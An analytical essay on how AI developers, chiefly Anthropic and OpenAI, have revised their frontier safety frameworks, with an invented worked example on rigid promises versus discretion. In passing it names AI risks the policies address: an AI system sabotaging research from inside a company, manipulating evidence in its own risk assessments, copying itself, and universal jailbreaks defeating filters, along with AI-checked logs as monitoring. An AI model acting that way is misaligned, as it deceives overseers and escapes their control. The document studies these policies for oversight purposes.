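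AI frameworks have both a broad audience and a careful one, which explains why Karnofsky complains that many people treat any loosening as dishonourable in itself. He would like them to judge each revision on its merits. Mowshowitz reports that almost all mainstream coverage of version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework described it as the company abandoning its core safety promises. Lohmann's theory predicts this reaction from a broad audience. A careful audience would need to see the changes before judging them, and Zhu's figures suggest that it often cannot.

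Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace the wording of the escape clause in Anthropic's old policy. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own contribution, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Karnofsky doubts that this would have produced the public alarm people imagined. He expects that in the grey zone hardly anyone would have reacted, and rivals would have learned that they could scrap commitments without consequences.

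### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Tarn has promised a safeguard that costs 10. When its model reaches the threshold, the safeguard has a 0.7 probability of being necessary, in which case it averts a harm of 50. Otherwise it does nothing useful. Someone who knew whether the safeguard was necessary would buy it only if it was. The table shows how much worse each arrangement does than that ideal.

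| Arrangement | Loss if the safeguard is necessary | Loss if it is not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn keeps a rigid promise | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Tarn may drop the promise freely, and does | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| A reviewer decides, and is right with probability a | 40 × (1 − a) | 10 × (1 − a) | 31 × (1 − a) |

The 40 is the harm of 50 minus the 10 that Tarn saves. The expected loss is 0.7 × 40 under free dropping and 0.3 × 10 under the rigid promise. The reviewer does better than the rigid promise when 31 × (1 − a) is less than 3, which means a must exceed about 0.90. That is a demanding standard for a judgement about poorly understood risks. But even a reviewer who tossed a coin would have an expected loss of only 15.5, a little over half the loss under free dropping.

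If Tarn would abandon its rigid promise one time in ten anyway, the expected loss is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 28, or 5.5, and the reviewer needs an accuracy of only about 0.82. Other changes to the numbers shift the required accuracy further.

| Change to the example | Loss under the rigid promise | Accuracy the reviewer must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.90 |
| Tarn abandons the promise one time in ten | 5.5 | 0.82 |
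| Tarn abandons it half the time | 15.5 | 0.50 |
| The safeguard is necessary with probability 0.2 | 8 | 0.50 |
| The harm is 500 | 3 | 0.99 |
| The harm is 500 and Tarn abandons the promise one time in ten | 37 | 0.89 |

Much of the dispute is about how likely a commitment is to be right. If the probability is 0.2, the rigid promise and free dropping both lose 8, so the promise has no advantage. People who favour revision think many commitments are like this, and they may be correct about some. A promise to filter out advice on making pathogens is probably more likely to be right than a promise to follow one particular security technique.

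The assumption that Tarn always drops the safeguard is harsh. It is plausible if Tarn cares only about its own losses, because if it bore a tenth of the harm, it would lose 5 by dropping a necessary safeguard and save 10. But companies also have reputations and staff with convictions, which may lead them to keep some necessary safeguards. If Tarn always drops useless safeguards, letting it decide alone is better than a rigid promise only if it keeps more than about 89 per cent of the necessary ones. Anyone who wants developers to decide alone is in effect claiming that they would keep necessary safeguards about that often.

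The example also assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate about necessary and useless safeguards, which is doubtful. This matters because wrongly dropping a safeguard causes four times the loss of wrongly keeping one. A reviewer who is right about 95 per cent of necessary safeguards and 80 per cent of useless ones loses 2, which is better than the rigid promise. If those percentages are swapped, the loss is 5.75, which is worse. The example leaves out the cost of the review and the time it takes.

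A fixed penalty for dropping safeguards could replace the reviewer. If Tarn bears a tenth of the harm, it gains 5 by dropping a necessary safeguard and 10 by dropping a useless one, so a penalty of 7 would stop only the harmful choice, provided Tarn knows whether the safeguard is necessary. If Tarn bears none of the harm, it gains 10 either way, and no fixed penalty can deter the harmful choice without also deterring the harmless one. The audience would then have to punish unjustified changes more heavily than justified ones, and it would need much the same knowledge as the reviewer to do so.

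The example's most doubtful assumption is that a test has already correctly flagged the model and that the safeguard then works. If the test misses the danger, nobody will face a decision.

### Do rigid promises distort what companies report?

Karnofsky's strongest argument is that rigid promises distort the information they depend on. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

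Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, accept that this incentive existed, and compare three options that Anthropic had:

- It could keep its promise to pause, and actually pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would then fall behind other developers and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- It could keep the promise and invoke the escape clause when the time came. That would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.
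- It could drop the promise, explain why, and introduce other measures, as it did in version 3.0.

They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Their reaction was rather negative at first, and they still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger in a way that a published report cannot be. They worry less about the loss because they had already thought a pause unlikely.

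If a company would probably break its promise, the case for strict rules is much weaker, but free revision is not necessarily better. In the worked example, a promise that fails half the time loses 15.5, while free dropping loses 28, because the promise still works the other half of the time. Free revision is better only if each failure does more than 25 in extra damage that an open change would not. Concealment could do such damage, since regulators and rivals would be acting on false reports. In his testimony, Karnofsky describes pressure but gives no case in which it changed a result.

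Anthropic's announcement in November that it had reached its threshold for automated research fits his prediction, because Version 3.0 had made that declaration less burdensome. But one case is weak evidence, and a share offering gave Anthropic other reasons to be candid with investors.

Even without the promise, a company has other reasons to understate risk. Collman and colleagues argue that an honest estimate of total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to question whether AI companies should be doing this work. These pressures exist whatever a framework commits a company to. The temptation in the second option also partly remains, because Anthropic may still, with approval from its board and its Trust, justify going ahead by comparing its risks with those of competitors. All three options leave the choice with Anthropic, and the comparison doesn't include one in which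 an outsider rules on the change.

### Was the promise worth having because it was costly?

Mowshowitz agrees that if Anthropic was not going to keep its promises, it did well to admit this early rather than just before a release. But he disagrees with Karnofsky about the public anger over revisions. Karnofsky treats it as a sign that people had misunderstood the policy, while Mowshowitz thinks it was what enforced the promises. In his view, a company that removes commitments because people get angry when it breaks them has removed the only thing that held it to them. He regards published goals as helpful but weak, because they do little once a company has decided not to act on them.

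Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that Anthropic's old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it to account for breaking a promise. Holding developers to account for promising what they could not deliver gives other companies a reason to promise carefully, though Karnofsky worries that they will promise nothing instead.

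Karnofsky believes the old policy led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons than it otherwise would have. He credits everyone in the company knowing that leadership had publicly set this goal, and thinks embarrassment over missing it is a strong enough motive. A critic could instead credit the threat of having to stop. The old policy included both the public goal and the threat, so its record doesn't show how much each contributed. Version 3.0 keeps the public goals but drops the threat, which makes it something of a test of whether public goals are enough, although Anthropic mostly judges for itself whether it has met them.

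Chris Painter of METR said that without a fixed line whose crossing halts work, danger could increase slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm, an effect he called "frog-boiling". A rigid threshold can prevent this even if it is set somewhat wrong, because crossing it forces a decision.

Collman and colleagues reviewed five frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none provided for any probability estimates. They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, how often its tests miss a danger, how reliable its safeguards are, and how much remaining risk it will accept. Mature industries do this, they argue, and NASA publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would stop.

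They also noticed that Anthropic's original policy promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. The company later removed that sentence while still promising to pause. A company that has set money aside can more easily keep an expensive promise, so the deletion probably weakened the promise to pause long before Anthropic dropped it.

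## What did Anthropic change in its policy, and when?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since, the longest record of revision of any developer. The changelog at the end of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists each revision, with reasons for most of them.

Anthropic changed its central promise the most. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. In version 3.4, fourteen months later, the company recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

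Before version 3.0, Anthropic grouped its required safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its models ran under ASL-2 until May 2025, when it first switched on ASL-3, a stricter set of security controls and filters. The last column of the table shows which events were close to each revision, because a developer gains most from loosening a commitment when a model is about to trigger it.

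| Version | Main changes | Direction | Anthropic's reason | What was close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | test interval up from three months to six; self-copying ability becomes a checkpoint; new threshold for AI research | mixed | short interval led to poorer tests; old trigger was too low | an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one week later |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | new thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | mixed | thresholds do not come in neat levels | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
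| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers fewer kinds of insider | looser | insider theft adds little to the risks in question | first use of ASL-3, eight days later |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | no more promise to pause; higher security becomes an industry recommendation; new Risk Reports and Roadmap | looser on safeguards, tighter on reporting | one company's pause could leave the world less safe | a research threshold that Anthropic found hard to rule out |
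| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | new definition of the threshold for automated AI research | looser than one reading of the old text | readers found the wording unclear | the same area of ability |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | the Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | tighter | none given | no particular threshold |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | new wording of the threshold for novel weapons | unclear from the changelog | to track the threat better | the models in the August Risk Report |
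| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | narrower threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff see full Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | mostly looser | the threshold is hard to define; some information needs tighter control | the 15 July models that METR later reviewed |

### October 2024: longer intervals and fewer fixed tests

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In version 2.0, it extended the interval between tests to six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

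Anthropic had a sound reason for doubling its testing interval, though doing so after missing the old one by three days looks bad. It said that the short interval pushed teams to test often rather than well. Its review supported this, because some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. A late test does less harm than one that misses an ability altogether. However, under the longer interval, a model can gain abilities for twice as long before the company runs its full set of tests.

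A second lapse involved a safety margin. Under version 1.0, Anthropic's tests had to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model could become dangerous. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin. It replaced the number with informal forecasts because testing was too immature to support a precise figure. Collman and colleagues concluded that immature testing is also a reason for a larger margin.

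Anthropic also changed what its tests had to show. Previously, it fixed the tests in advance with the board's approval, and a model that passed them counted as safe enough. Version 2.0 required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is stricter because Anthropic can no longer rely on a weak official test. It is less demanding in another respect, because outsiders could check a fixed test but can only dispute the company's argument.

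Anthropic loosened its rules on autonomy more clearly. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered ASL-3. Version 2.0 made that ability a checkpoint, where Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its preparation of safeguards. The company said it had chosen the original trigger as a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were, and no longer thought the ability warranted ASL-3 at that level. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, because progress might then outpace its ability to assess new risks.

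Anthropic also replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with a description of the results they had to achieve. It moved many of the details to its website as "non-binding descriptions" of its plans. These details included approval by more than one person for access to model weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps of its offices for hidden devices. By the following March the company had set up two of the bodies in these non-binding plans, an executive risk council and an in-house security team, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

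Anthropic published these lapses itself and judged that each posed minimal risk. It concluded from them that it needed to track its compliance better and make its rules more flexible.

### March and May 2025: two changes on the way to ASL-3

In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

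The same version dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, tests for ASL-4 should have been ready when the first ASL-3 model arrived. The company now promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It explained that thresholds do not naturally come in levels, which made the old scheme needlessly complicated. That is a fair criticism of the scheme, but the old promise would have produced tests that outsiders could ask to see, and reconsidering a list need not produce anything.

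The change was easy to miss. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic states that it decided not to keep the commitment. On the web page summarising its revisions, however, Anthropic described the updates as minor and mentioned the new promise but not the commitment it replaced. NBC DFW's report also covered only the new thresholds.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The journalist Garrison Lovely then reported in his newsletter Obsolete that the company was backing away from its promise to define ASL-4 first. Anthropic could answer that seven weeks earlier it had described abilities that would require more than ASL-3. But the promise had been about tests, and describing an ability does not establish how to measure it.

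Another dispute that month was over a footnote about which insiders the ASL-3 security standard excluded. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It activated ASL-3 on 22 May.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a company should not lower its standards at the last minute to meet them. He also doubted that the change was minor, because the category of sophisticated insiders seemed to include anyone with access to systems that process model weights, and outsiders did not know how many employees had that access.

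Anthropic had given its reasons in the changelog. For weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would get hold of a model without its filters, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the filters on any question) was more likely to cause this than theft. It concluded that employees added little risk because relatively few of them might be able to steal the weights. For automated research, it feared sabotage by the AI system from inside the company, a risk that mostly does not depend on stolen weights.

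The argument about weapons is incomplete. A single insider who copied the weights and put them online would give everybody an unfiltered model at once. How much that matters depends on how many employees have access, which Greenblatt was asking about. The reasons also do not explain the timing. Anthropic could have reached the same view in October 2024, when it last revised its list of excluded attackers and no model yet depended on the answer. In May, it could also have activated ASL-3 and admitted that one requirement was unfinished.

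### February 2026: the end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause dated from the first version of its policy. As Williams and Freund describe it, the company would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise remained in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and Anthropic removed it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

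Anthropic now separates the safeguards it expects to implement whatever other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it will promote but cannot follow alone. For example, at the current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, and recommendations for policymakers on detecting such threats. In 2025, a model that reached the equivalent threshold needed safeguards beyond ASL-3. Stronger security now appears only in the industry recommendations, at roughly level 4 of the five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop most attacks by leading state hacking groups.

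Anthropic justified the change with the usual argument for escape clauses, that a careful developer's pause may make nobody safer if others carry on. The company acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It rewrote the promise before it needed the old escape clause, and before anyone could see whether rivals would overtake a company that paused.

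On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level research. However, it said that this was becoming harder to establish, and that its conclusion relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

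The current policy has no entry-level threshold. The remaining threshold applies to models that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic writes in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, although it had one until February. The change removed an early point at which the company had to declare something, but its effect is limited. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and published one when it announced Opus 4.6. Under the new policy, regular Risk Reports cover the same danger whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

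According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported that its old approach had pushed it to build stronger safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks. Anthropic also reported that the approach had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and that governments had acted slowly. Mowshowitz thinks the new policy is designed around flexibility, so its exact wording matters less than that of earlier versions.

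The argument was still going in October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included version 3.0 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Amodei replied with his own list, which Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It included the company's support for SB 53, its aggressive filtering of biology questions and its decision to delay its Mythos model. These are examples of Anthropic showing restraint to its own disadvantage, which is relevant evidence about its character. But they don't address Calvin's narrower complaint that the company gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

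### The escape clause from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first escape clause let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic promised to consult governments first. From version 2.0, it was enough for a rival without equivalent safeguards to pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its extra contribution to the danger would be small.

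Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had no general duty to delay, so it no longer needs an exception to one. Instead, an appendix on competitors lists the situations in which it takes on a duty to delay. The table compares the old and new positions for a model that crosses a threshold before strong safeguards are ready. In the current policy, the relevant threshold is the one for automated AI research.

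| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | wait for safeguards | delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show that its risks are contained | wait for safeguards | delay until Anthropic matches their overall protection |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | may lower safeguards, with public acknowledgement and lobbying | no duty to delay |
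| Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing | wait for safeguards | Anthropic uses its best judgement |

The last row changes most. Anthropic's duty used to apply even under uncertainty, but now it usually doesn't, and Anthropic expects to lack enough information "in many cases". Rival companies rarely publish how well they protect their weights. In the second row, one careless company is enough to remove the duty, even if several others are careful. The appendix also makes a weaker commitment that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay anything.

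Anthropic kept parts of the old clause as reporting duties. It still promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks rivals would create much of the danger anyway. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals while industry-wide risk is high, its Risk Report must describe the competition, the benefits of continuing, and what the company did to alert the public and encourage regulation. The old clause required Anthropic to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to act, while the current policy requires it to report whatever steps it took.

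Anthropic also loosened its rule on notice of policy changes. Before version 3.0, it promised to update the public text before any change took effect. It may now publish the update on the day the change takes effect. The practical loss is small, because an hour's notice would have satisfied the old rule, but a company that wanted to give outsiders time to object would have required more notice.

### Four revisions between April and July 2026

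Anthropic revised its new policy five weeks after adopting it. Version 3.0 had described dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either that AI doubled the rate of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to reach. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, because experiments still need computing power and time.

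Anthropic acknowledged in the changelog that some of the changes to the threshold were substantive, but left this out on its website. In the same version of the policy, it made explicit that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require this. Anthropic could already do so, and the addition created no new duty.

Anthropic clearly tightened its policy in version 3.2, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over outside reviews. In version 3.3, it changed the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". It is not clear from the changelog which way the threshold moved, so readers have to compare the two versions.

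It is hard to establish whether the threshold has widened or narrowed since March 2025. The older one applied to a model that substantially helped a moderately resourced state programme. The current one applies to a model that lets a well-resourced team do without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic describes such a team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which is more modest than many state programmes, so the threshold is wider in that respect. But the model must now stand in for a world-leading expert, and a model could substantially help a programme long before it could do that. The weapons must also be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

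Version 3.4 made the largest change to the threshold for automated research. Anthropic illustrates the measure with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, giving a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling the rate of progress means making two such years' gains in one year, an 81-fold increase.

In July Anthropic settled that progress crosses the threshold only if it is twice as fast as the company would expect without significant AI contributions, and also twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without them. Suppose progress has been ninefold a year, but easy improvements run out and human researchers without AI tools would now manage only threefold. If AI tools keep the gain at ninefold, the company is making two years of progress in one compared with what its staff could do alone, but it does not cross the threshold because it is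 moving no faster than before. Anthropic argued that where AI merely offsets a slowdown, the trend may well continue at the same pace, and it intends the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

That is a coherent reading of a threshold about speed, but several of the dangers attached to the threshold do not depend on speed. In its recommendations for models past the threshold, Anthropic warns that AI systems may by then do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. In the example, AI tools produce half of each year's progress, so this danger is present even though the threshold is not met.

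Under the same version, Anthropic has to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. It used to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. The company attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some material. A large group of informed employees is still a check on management, but the required number no longer rises as the company grows. Anthropic also allowed several outside reviewers to divide a report between them, as long as at least one reads each part. One change made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public report, which it had already done in its previous report.

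The redline for each version shows that version's edits but not how edits add up across versions. Anthropic changed its thresholds for both automated research and novel weapons between the previous Risk Report and the August one, so the August findings on these two dangers are not based on quite the same thresholds as the earlier ones.

### Has Anthropic kept the Roadmap's rule?

The Frontier Safety Roadmap partly replaced the required safeguards. In it, Anthropic sets goals for security, alignment, filters and policy, and promises to report whether it meets them. Anthropic hopes that setting and reporting on these goals will force different parts of the company to cooperate on work that competes with commercial priorities.

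Anthropic's rule that it "will strive to avoid" easing a goal merely because it cannot achieve it leaves the company a lot of discretion. It may change goals because its understanding has evolved, and a company that has just missed a target can usually cite something it has learned to justify a change. Staff, the board and the Trust receive the full Roadmap, but the public gets a redacted version. However, Anthropic keeps past Roadmaps online, and its Risk Reports must cover changes to goals and any failures to meet them.

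The rule has mattered little for the goals Anthropic has recorded as complete so far. On 2 April 2026 the company announced that it had met two goals, both of which it could finish by deciding to do them. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for running the projects. The other was to write an internal report on whether changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

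The third goal, the internal method for finding jailbreaks, was harder. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set the target on 19 February. According to its archive of former goals, it built an automated system and compared it with the bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks) it ran on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. It judged the goal complete on 6 October, nearly three months early.

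This case does not fit the pattern of a company easing its targets after missing them, but it leaves two doubts. Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. The wording also gives Anthropic a little leeway, because the Roadmap goal lets the internal team match the bounty participants, while the policy's summary requires it to do better. The first real test of the rule will come when Anthropic misses a difficult target and must either admit the failure or redefine the goal.

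Anthropic has also added goals. In its Roadmap of 19 October, it planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company argued that measures against releasing dangerous models may need to be accompanied by measures on the speed of research, the subject of the threshold it had revised in July.

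### The threshold that Anthropic declared met in November 2026

Just before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news article about the report, does not quote the name of that part. It is almost certainly the threshold for automated AI research, because Anthropic had just changed its offering documents from "may imminently meet" that threshold to "has met". Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), a Romanian report, dates the earlier wording to 2 November and the later wording to 10 November.

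Anthropic had revised the wording of that threshold three times in the same year, in February, April and July. In August it still held that its models had not reached the threshold, and METR spent eleven weeks investigating the claim. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, summarises METR's findings. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

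These figures suggest that the July revision did not determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The revision excluded cases in which AI merely keeps progress at its old pace, but METR found that the pace had risen. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) applies the July text to METR's findings and concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on both parts of the definition: the doubled rate of progress and its plausible link to automation. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

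The comparison is inexact because the policy measures progress against the fastest extended rate without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models, while METR's headline figure compares one year with the last. The evidence is also hard for others to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He also promises a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

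Crossing the threshold triggers the company's own plan for this level of ability, in addition to the outside reviews and the duties to delay. The plan includes the security research projects, systematic tests of the goals of the company's models, and logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems check for signs of trouble.

An outside review of the research section had happened by 5 November, although Anthropic's August position did not require it to commission one. The date on which Anthropic declared the threshold met therefore made no difference to the review. It could have mattered more for the duties to delay. If Anthropic had reached METR's view in July, it would have had to ask four months sooner whether it had a clear lead over its rivals and, if so, whether it could show that catastrophic risk was contained.

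On 30 November, in the essay that outlined his proposals for legislation, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models as well as the six-week delay to the next one's training, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He described the training delay as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular risk, and the report does not connect either measure to the policy. In the same essay, he wrote that halting AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic has therefore accepted costly delays without a rule requiring them, which supports those who thought the old promise unnecessary. But it also chose how long the delays would last and can end them when it likes.

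## What did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers change?

OpenAI replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It announced another rewrite in August 2026, when one of its models was approaching the framework's highest level of danger. Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025, and xAI replaced a draft with a finished policy about three months later than it had promised.

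### How OpenAI's release rule changed

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It graded each model both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that grade was High or lower.

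The rule was harder to check than it looked, because OpenAI planned to get the second grade by rerunning the same tests with the safeguards switched on. Suppose an invented company, Tarn, does this. Its model helps 12 per cent of volunteers without filters and 2 per cent with them, because the filtered model refuses to answer. Tarn records the lower figure and releases the model. A week later someone publishes a jailbreak, and the model is as dangerous as it was without filters. The second test had measured only how the model responds to direct requests.

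In version 2, OpenAI called this approach flawed and dropped it. The company now lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to each, tests how well they work, and collects the results in a Safeguards Report. Its Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

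This is a good example of a company correcting a mistake. But the old rule at least had a fixed grade, and OpenAI has not said how much remaining risk is too much under the new one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post that criticizes the company on most points, welcomes the end of the old test but objects that "sufficiently minimize" would suit any level of danger and so commits OpenAI to very little.

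### What else changed in April 2025

OpenAI also introduced five criteria for the abilities it tracks, drawn partly from Meta's framework. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research category, which it studies without firm requirements, because building such weapons takes classified information and scarce materials.

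OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under the beta, a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" would have been rated High, and OpenAI could not have released it without reducing the risk. The company now relies on usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning with its products, and on investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, called the framework an example of the industry's hubris. The critical blog post supported the removal, though it expressed some worry about manipulation and deception. The fifth criterion largely excludes persuasion in advance, because damage to elections that builds up over years is neither immediate nor clearly beyond remedy.

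The table compares other parts of the two versions. Its last column shows whether OpenAI listed each change in the change log at the end of version 2.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that lets anyone make a known biological weapon | Critical | High | looser | only by implication |
| Critical threshold for cyberattacks | attacks on all software | attacks on many well-protected critical systems | tighter | no |
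| Ability to survive and copy itself | Critical | research category | looser | yes |
| Independent audits | of test results and safeguards | outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | looser | no |
| When to test | includes every doubling of effective compute | before releases, and at a chosen point in development if forecasts justify it | looser | no |
| Emergency drills | about once a year | given lower priority | looser | yes |
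| Proposal to change the framework | must include the evidence against the change | no such requirement | looser | no |
| Review of the framework | no fixed interval | at least once a year | tighter | no |

OpenAI's log leaves out changes that strengthened its framework as well as changes that weakened it, so the omissions could be careless or deliberate. The change to the audit promise is the hardest omission to excuse, because outsiders could have asked to see the audits. According to the critical blog post, OpenAI had ignored the promise anyway, and the new wording is weaker but more honest.

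Losing the requirement to present evidence against a change matters most for revision. Under the beta, whoever proposed a new text had to give the Safety Advisory Group the arguments on both sides, and the board received them without having to ask. Under version 2, the group still makes a recommendation, but nobody has to set out the opposing case. The board can still demand reports and reverse decisions.

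Some of the thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI now measures how much a model helps would-be weapon makers relative to the tools available in 2021, so the threshold does not rise as everyday AI products improve, which is a sensible protection against gradual loosening. But OpenAI used to rate a model Critical if it put a known biological weapon within anyone's reach, and that rating restricted the model's development as well as its release. It now rates such a model High and may keep developing it under suitable security.

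### The empty space at the Critical level

Version 2 has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards before release at both levels, and also during development at Critical. The company listed examples of safeguards and security controls for High, but for Critical its instruction in all three categories was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard.

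OpenAI had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it did. Leaving the standard unwritten was defensible in April 2025, since nobody knew what such a model would be like. It also gave OpenAI a strict default, because development would have to stop if no standard was ready. But on a literal reading, the halt ends when OpenAI has written the standard, and OpenAI decides what the standard is.

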